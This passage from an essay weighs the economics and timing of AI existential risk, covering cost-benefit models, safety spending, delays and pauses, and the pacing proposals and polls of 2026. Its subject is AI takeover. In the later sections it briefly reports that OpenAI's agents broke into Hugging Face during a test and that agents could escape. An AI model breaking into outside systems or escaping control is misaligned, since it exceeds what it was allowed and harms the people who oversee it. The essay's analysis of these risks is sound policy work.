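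A single figure for the risk can therefore be misleading. Growiec and Prettner break it into steps:

risk = chance that AGI arrives × chance that it takes over × chance that its goals are wrong at the start or go wrong later.

(They use the term "transformative AI", which they hold to a somewhat higher standard than AGI.) Someone who puts every step at 50%, counting goals that are wrong at the start and goals that go wrong later as separate steps, gets an overall risk of 19%. Someone who is certain AGI will arrive but thinks a takeover unlikely can get 20%. But if AGI did arrive, the first person would expect a 38% chance of disaster and the second still 20%, so the two should disagree about whether to build it.

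Companies that promise a century of medical progress in a decade can't dismiss the danger as science fiction without contradicting themselves. A sceptic who calls the danger hype should also expect much less growth than the developers do. However, narrow tools may deliver some of the medical gains with little risk of a takeover.

AI systems less capable than AGI can also cause disasters, through misuse or accident. In an interview for Stanford's business school, Jones describes two worst cases, one of which is an AI-engineered virus in the wrong hands (Gilson, 2026). Designing such a virus would not require a machine that could do most jobs. OpenAI already rates GPT-6.2 as Critical for hacking and High for biology.

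Modest gains can't justify much of this risk. Correcting the more obviously outdated inputs to Acemoglu's formula gives a productivity gain of 3% to 4.5% over ten years. A permanent rise of that size in everyone's income would justify only about a 0.5% to 0.7% risk of death, at any of the usual curvatures of the utility function. In Jones's terms, a 5% chance of a pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would by itself be a 0.5% risk of death, enough to reach the low end of that range. People who expect AI to be an ordinary technology forecast small gains, so they have reason to insist on strict safeguards against misuse.

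### How much to spend on safety

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that companies will build advanced AI anyway and asks how much would be worth spending to make it less dangerous. He starts with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP to limit a disease with a death rate of around 0.3%. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person.

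In his main case, he assumes a 1% chance of extinction within about ten years. He also assumes that spending could remove at most half of this risk, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. He calculates that the United States should then spend 15.8% of GDP a year. Changing one assumption at a time gives results from 5.9%, if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk, to 29.5%, if people care about one future generation as well as themselves. In 10 million simulations with varying inputs, the average was 8.1%. In about a third of them, the best amount to spend was zero, because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it. He told Gilson that the right figure is at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

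Jones's main case supports spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which would cost about $134,000 per person. This would lower the risk of death from 1% to 0.67%, a benefit worth only $33,000 at $10 million a life. Jones seems to have counted only one year of the well-being that people would lose over ten years of spending. If all ten years were counted, his main case would justify no spending. With a risk of 5%, the AI researchers' median estimate, his other assumptions would justify spending about 8% of GDP a year.

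A rougher test does not use the model. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion. Spending $310 billion a year for ten years would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of everyone's death by about 0.09 percentage points, for example from 1% to 0.91%. It is hard to know whether the spending would do that. At $1 million a year per researcher, including computers, $310 billion would employ 310,000 people, whereas Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that about 400 people worldwide worked in 2022 on making AI pursue the goals people intend.

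Actual spending is far lower, though recent totals are hard to find. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate of around $50 million in 2020 for reducing catastrophic risks from AI. We can guess at a more recent figure from Anthropic's accounts. The company spent $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, and in a sample week in July, 6% of its research computing went to safety. If half of the $10 billion went to research and that week was typical, Anthropic was spending about $1.2 billion a year on computing for safety. Five developers doing the same would spend $6 billion a year, about 2% of Jones's minimum.

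The case for spending more than that is much stronger than the case for spending any particular share of GDP. Another $5 billion a year for ten years would pay for itself if it reduced the chance of extinction by 1 in 68,000, even if we count only American lives.

Growiec and Prettner's own figures are larger still. With logarithmic utility, a planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. This sacrifice is smaller than it sounds because they assume 30% annual growth, which would return consumption to today's level within eight years. The result doesn't imply that people should give up 87.5% of their income now.

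### People who aren't born yet

All these calculations can leave out future generations. Extinction would prevent their lives, while AGI would do little for many of them because they would be rich without it. With growth of 2% a year, someone living in 2300 would already be more than 200 times as rich as people today. For that person, with a curvature of 2, unlimited income would justify a risk of only 0.06%. As Jones gives the distant future more weight, the acceptable risk falls to zero, even if AI brings unlimited income.

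Longer lives reverse this result. In one of Jones's examples with little discounting of the future, AI that halved the death rate would justify a risk of catastrophe of over 90%. One reason to distrust this example is that the lower death rate makes the population grow faster forever, which multiplies the value of the future by about eleven. In another example, where the number of births stays fixed and lifespans double, Jones finds that a 50% risk would be justified.

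Discounting can produce equally strange results in the other direction. With a curvature of 1.5 and a 3% discount rate, Growiec and Prettner's planner would accept AI that was certain to kill everyone, as long as it did so at least 196 years after taking over. At 3% a year, everything after that date has only 0.28% of the total weight.

The philosopher David Thorstad questions whether preventing one catastrophe would save a long future. *Summary: High risk, low reward* condenses his argument. If humanity has a 20% chance of dying out in every century, it can expect to survive about four more, and removing all of this century's danger would add just one. Saving a very long future requires the danger to fall afterwards and stay low. That might happen if AI is a problem people have to solve only once, but it wouldn't if each new generation of AI brought a new danger.

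Governments can act without settling this argument. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which counts only people alive now, already justifies spending much more to prevent catastrophes. They also think a democracy can't base its policy on the value of the far future, because doing so would require extreme sacrifices from today's voters.

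### Who agreed to the gamble?

The formulas treat humanity as one person deciding for herself. Growiec and Prettner expect that, in practice, a few political leaders or heads of AI companies will decide for everyone. They think these people's careers suggest an unusually low aversion to existential risk, and that competition may make them feel forced to take the risk.

Even people with the same attitude to risk would disagree about how much to accept if their incomes differed. With a curvature of 2, someone living on a quarter of the average American income should accept a risk of up to 55% for a tenfold rise in income, while someone with four times the average should accept about 3%. By this reasoning, the heads of AI companies should be among the people least willing to take the risk, because more money can hardly improve their lives. If they still want to go ahead, they must think the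 risk is very low, expect to live longer, care about what other people would gain, or want something besides income.

The 55% applies only if the world's poor receive ten times their income, which no developer has guaranteed, and it doesn't mean that they have agreed to anything. Governments can also raise poor people's incomes in ways that don't endanger everyone else.

Requiring every person's consent would rule out power stations and air travel as well as AGI. Governments instead limit the risks that people may impose on others, and voters can remove governments that set those limits badly. Britain's safety regulator, for example, says that industry should normally expose members of the public to a yearly risk of death of no more than 1 in 10,000. A 5% risk spread over ten years is about 1 in 200 a year, or 50 times that limit. A legislature could choose a higher limit for AI because the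 benefits might be greater. But developers would then have to show that their systems met it, and nobody yet knows how to do that for a danger with no past cases to measure.

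## What would slower development cost, and what would it buy?

A society that would accept a 10% risk of catastrophe to get AGI might still do better to wait until the risk is lower. If it waits, some people will die before the benefits arrive, and everyone else will have fewer years to enjoy them. Whether waiting is still the better choice depends mostly on how much safer AI becomes in the meantime.

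### The price of two years

In Jones's logarithmic example, a tenfold income raises the value of a year of life from 6 units to 8.3. Suppose people have 40 years left, and AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone on the day its makers deploy it. Deploying it now is worth

0.90 × 8.3 × 40 = 298.8 units.

Waiting two years gives people two ordinary years and then the gamble, with 38 years left:

2 × 6 + (1 − p) × 8.3 × 38,

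where p is the risk after the delay. The two options are equal when p is 9.07%, so the delay breaks even if it cuts the risk by about 0.9 percentage points. For other cases, the rule is

cut needed = delay ÷ (years left − delay) × (highest acceptable risk − present risk).

The highest acceptable risk in this example is 28%. If the present risk is higher, nobody should want AI deployed yet, and waiting has no downside.

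| Change to the example | Cut needed for a two-year delay | As a share of the present risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 points | 9% |
| 20 years left instead of 40 | 2.0 points | 20% |
| 60 years left | 0.6 points | 6% |
| Present risk of 2% | 1.4 points | 68% |
| Present risk of 20% | 0.4 points | 2% |
| AI would also save everyone who dies during the delay | 2.3 points | 23% |

If the risk from AI is only 1%, even removing all of it would not make up for a two-year delay, so people who think AI is fairly safe have good reason to be impatient.

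The last row matters most to anyone hoping for cures. About 170,000 people die every day, which adds up to 1.5% of humanity over two years. The row is based on the assumption that AI would have given each of them the same 40 years as everyone else. New medicines need years of trials, but this makes little difference because a two-year delay to AI would delay the trials too.

In another respect, the example overstates the cost of delay, because incomes would not rise tenfold overnight. If AI raised growth from 2.5% to 4% a year, as in the Forecasting Research Institute's rapid scenario, starting two years late would leave incomes about 3% lower in later years. If a year of life is worth six years' consumption, cutting the risk by 0.5 percentage points would make up for that loss. If AI added only 0.4 percentage points a year to growth, a cut of 0.13 points would be enough.

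### Ten million years for one percentage point

These sums count only people now alive. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, considered everyone who might ever live. He estimated that the stars in our supercluster of galaxies could support 10²³ people at a time. On that basis, each second of delay in settling the supercluster loses more than ten trillion potential lives. This seems to be an argument for developing technology as fast as possible.

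Bostrom draws the opposite conclusion, that safety always comes before speed for someone who gives future lives full weight. Galaxies last for billions of years, so humanity's future could too. If it could last a billion years, a one-year delay would lose a billionth of it, while raising the risk of extinction by one percentage point would lose a hundredth of it on average. Cutting the risk by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of ten million years, far longer than any real policy would delay AI.

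The conclusion still holds if humanity's future is much shorter. In David Thorstad's example, humanity can expect to last only about 400 more years. Cutting the risk by one percentage point then justifies a delay of four years rather than ten million, and a two-year delay must cut the risk by at least half a percentage point to be worthwhile.

Delay can also raise the risk of extinction, because humanity remains exposed to other dangers that advanced AI might help prevent. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the two risks against each other. In such a model, waiting another year is worthwhile as long as it reduces the risk from AI by more than the risk that other dangers pose during that year. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational to accept an AI risk of a few percent.

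### Surgery for a fatal condition

Bostrom noted in 2003 that someone concerned only with existing people would have more reason to want speed, since those people might die before the benefits arrive. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he applies this argument to AI, comparing superintelligence to a risky heart operation on a patient who will die without it. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. If AI permanently gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. An immediate launch would then raise average life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone was below 97%. If AI added only 20 years, the risk would have to be below 33%.

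He then assumes the risk falls each year as safety research advances. The table, from the web version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, shows how long people should wait to maximise their remaining years of life.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | no wait | no wait | no wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | no wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
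| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The longest waits are justified when the danger is high and research reduces it slowly. A short wait is enough if research reduces the danger quickly, and waiting achieves little if research hardly reduces it at all.

The model makes waiting look more costly than it is. To get an average of 40 years, Bostrom assumes that 2.5% of people die every year, starting now. That would be over 550,000 deaths a day, more than three times the actual number, because most people alive today will die decades from now. The difference matters for short delays. With a 10% risk that falls by a tenth each year, his formula recommends launching at once. With today's actual death rate of about 0.75%, it recommends waiting nearly five years. (The right answer is somewhat less, since the death rate of people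 now alive rises as they age.)

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have built a system capable of AGI, because researchers can then study the system itself instead of guessing what it will be like. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach that stage quickly, then pause for months or a few years before full deployment.

This advice depends on the danger coming mainly at deployment. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so a system can do harm before anyone deploys it. If a more capable system could escape in the same way, rushing to build it would bring much of the danger sooner, and the pause might come too late.

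The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full Speed Ahead*, calls *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* an argument for accelerating AI and finds that position abhorrent in the present circumstances. On LessWrong, a critic complained that the paper's calculation assumes away almost every moral and practical problem, and predicted that people would quote it in favour of speed anyway. Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the narrow view on its own, but that it could be one part of a more plausible one. His defence is fair, but it also means that nobody should treat the 97% as a risk worth taking. Bostrom himself points out that most people would refuse a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying at once.

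The best timing also differs from person to person. A 75-year-old with heart disease has more reason to want AI soon than a healthy student, who can wait ten years for a safer version. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off, including the sick and the poor, would favour an earlier launch.

### Waiting to find out

A delay can be useful even if nobody makes AI safer, because people may learn how dangerous it is. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study an economy that can adopt a new technology one industry at a time. The technology raises growth but may turn out to have disastrous uses, and by the time people discover these, some industries may be unable to give it up. Their example is schools, which might be unable to remove chatbots even after finding that the chatbots harmed learning.

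In their worked example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and if it is, it arrives after 20 years on average. The chance of a disaster still to come falls with each year that passes without one, to about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40. Half of the industries using the technology can't switch back after a disaster, which costs them between one and five times what the technology produces. Under these assumptions, it is best to start with the industries where a disaster would do the least damage and add the others as confidence grows. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year.

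If the technology improves by 3.8% a year, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Faster improvement is a reason to adopt more slowly because a more capable technology does more damage in a disaster, and because starting a few years late loses only a small part of benefits that will keep growing for a long time. This result holds only where the damage would outweigh the benefits. In industries with less to lose, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

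In this model, unregulated companies adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing its use, or barring it from the most dangerous industries until the risk has fallen. They warn that their conclusions depend on the model's assumptions. The assumption that people learn about the danger just by waiting is doubtful for AI, because developers discovered by running their agents that the agents could escape.

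*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both kinds of learning and recommends a cap on how far a company may scale up a technology in each period, which the regulator raises or lowers as evidence comes in. The paper proves that such a cap gives the best guaranteed result when the regulator doesn't know what the company has learned privately. The cap stops a company that wants to go too fast. A company that chooses to go slower than the cap has probably seen something worrying, so society also benefits from its caution.

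The economist Joshua Gans concludes instead that, in many situations, making companies pay for harm afterwards works better than restricting them beforehand. This approach suits damage a company can afford to pay for, but not the largest disasters.

### How much safety does time buy?

Nobody has measured how much safer an extra month of safety research makes AI. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) shows how much depends on this, starting from estimates by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. In the project's example, AI developed at full speed takes 18 months to go from automating all software engineering to outdoing top experts at almost everything, with a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of it along the way.

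Suppose a regulator promises to keep the risk to about 1% a month and to delay AI by no more than a year, so that no rival can overtake. By the end, safety research would have to cut the danger to a 57th of what it would otherwise be, which takes almost six halvings. If each halving takes 2.9 months when a company uses all its computers for safety research, the research would take 17 months. The regulator has 30 months in all, and developers also need computers to build the AI. If safety research turned out to be less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, the regulator could not keep both promises under any policy.

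He proposes that a company first put all its computers into safety research and then develop AI at the original pace. Computing power in his model doubles every six months, so a company that starts a year late needs an eighth of its computers to follow the same path, instead of half. It can use the rest for safety work or to serve customers. In a version of this plan designed for less productive safety research, the chance of catastrophe is 8% instead of 75%, and customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years.

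Those numbers rest on one group's judgement, and 75% is far above most estimates. But the plan would still be worthwhile at a lower risk. If it cut a 5% risk by the same proportion, to about 0.5%, the gain would be 4.5 percentage points for at most a year's delay, about eight times what the break-even rule requires. A year's delay would stop being worthwhile only if the benefit were much smaller than Gan assumes. That is possible, because nobody yet knows whether today's methods will work on far more capable systems.

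### What the 2026 proposals ask for

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking for a way to slow AI development, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The number of signatories later passed 1,300, and Willison lists Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among them.

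The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political means of controlling the pace of automated AI research. It doesn't call for a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. The world currently "lacks the technical and governance tools" to control the pace, in the words quoted by Fortune (2026). Thezvi's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* supports the request and describes it as preparation for future coordination. Signatories can therefore keep working at full speed, so the letter is weak evidence that they would accept a slowdown.

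Amodei went further in September with his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate their pace, and that countries cooperate worldwide. The first is the only step that doesn't require anyone to slow down. According to Gan, he thinks slower progress could give researchers another year or two to work on controlling, understanding and testing AI, and that today's models make such research far more productive than it was a few years ago. ANI's "Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development..." (September 2026) reports that Anthropic committed itself only to bringing in outside evaluators, and that Altman promised to do the same.

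The AI Futures Project offers more specific rules. A government could stop companies from improving their best models while still letting them serve customers. It could make companies reserve minimum shares of their computing power, such as 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research. It could require them to use nine-month-old models for their own AI research. It could also cap the existential risk each company creates at, say, 1% a month. Inspectors could check compliance with the first three rules by looking at what the computers are doing. The risk cap is closest to what people care about, but nobody yet knows how to measure that risk.

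### Rivals, China and idle chips

Most objections to a slowdown concern who would take part. A company that stops alone may fall behind a less careful rival. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a consensus among developers that progress may soon need to slow but that no company can risk doing so alone. In September, Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need a joint slowdown and cited Meta's decision to delay a model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's "Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns" (September 2026). The delay shows that a company can hold back one product, but not that it would keep holding back while its rivals moved ahead.

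A government could bind all the companies in its own country, but not their foreign rivals. The AI Futures Project puts the leading country four to eight months ahead and thinks its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. On these figures, the United States could pause for some months without falling behind China, but not for several years. For a longer pause, it would need China's agreement. Bostrom suggests the two countries could suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres are idle. Inspectors could miss a secret data centre, and would find it even harder to detect a few researchers working on better algorithms.

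Chips could also pile up during a pause. If computing power doubled every six months, there would be 16 times as much after a two-year pause. Developers could then develop several generations of AI in weeks, with no time to learn from each one. Limiting the speed of development after the pause would prevent this, and so would Gan's plan, because the company returns to its original pace. A government could instead restrict purchases of new chips, but AI companies have already signed contracts for hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of computing. Stopping only the training of better models would cost them less, because they could keep selling the ones they have.

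Bostrom lists many other ways a pause could go wrong. It could come too early and leave people unwilling to pause again when it mattered, or an exemption for national security could move the work into secret military projects. A body strong enough to enforce a worldwide ban might itself be dangerous, and a temporary ban could become permanent. These are better arguments for a short pause with a fixed end than for no pause at all.

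A pause would also need government support. President Trump said in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, "Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue", September 2026). He and China's president agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold further talks. These steps could eventually help with inspections, but they don't limit how fast anyone develops AI. The industry has continued development since then, and by mid-November OpenAI had resumed its most advanced training and released GPT-6.2.

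### What pace do people want?

In polls, most Americans have favored caution. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development, while 9% preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible. A poll published that October by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for restrictions, found that 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe, or should never be developed. Both surveys predate the incidents of 2026. Accepting a pause also goes much further than wanting safety rules, and people might answer differently if the question mentioned China or delayed cancer treatments.

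AI researchers were more divided when AI Impacts surveyed them in 2023. About 35% thought slower progress over the next five years would be best for humanity, 38% wanted faster progress, and 27% preferred the current speed. In November 2026, voters in several places backed restrictions on data centres, though they may have been more worried about noise and electricity bills than about the pace of AI.
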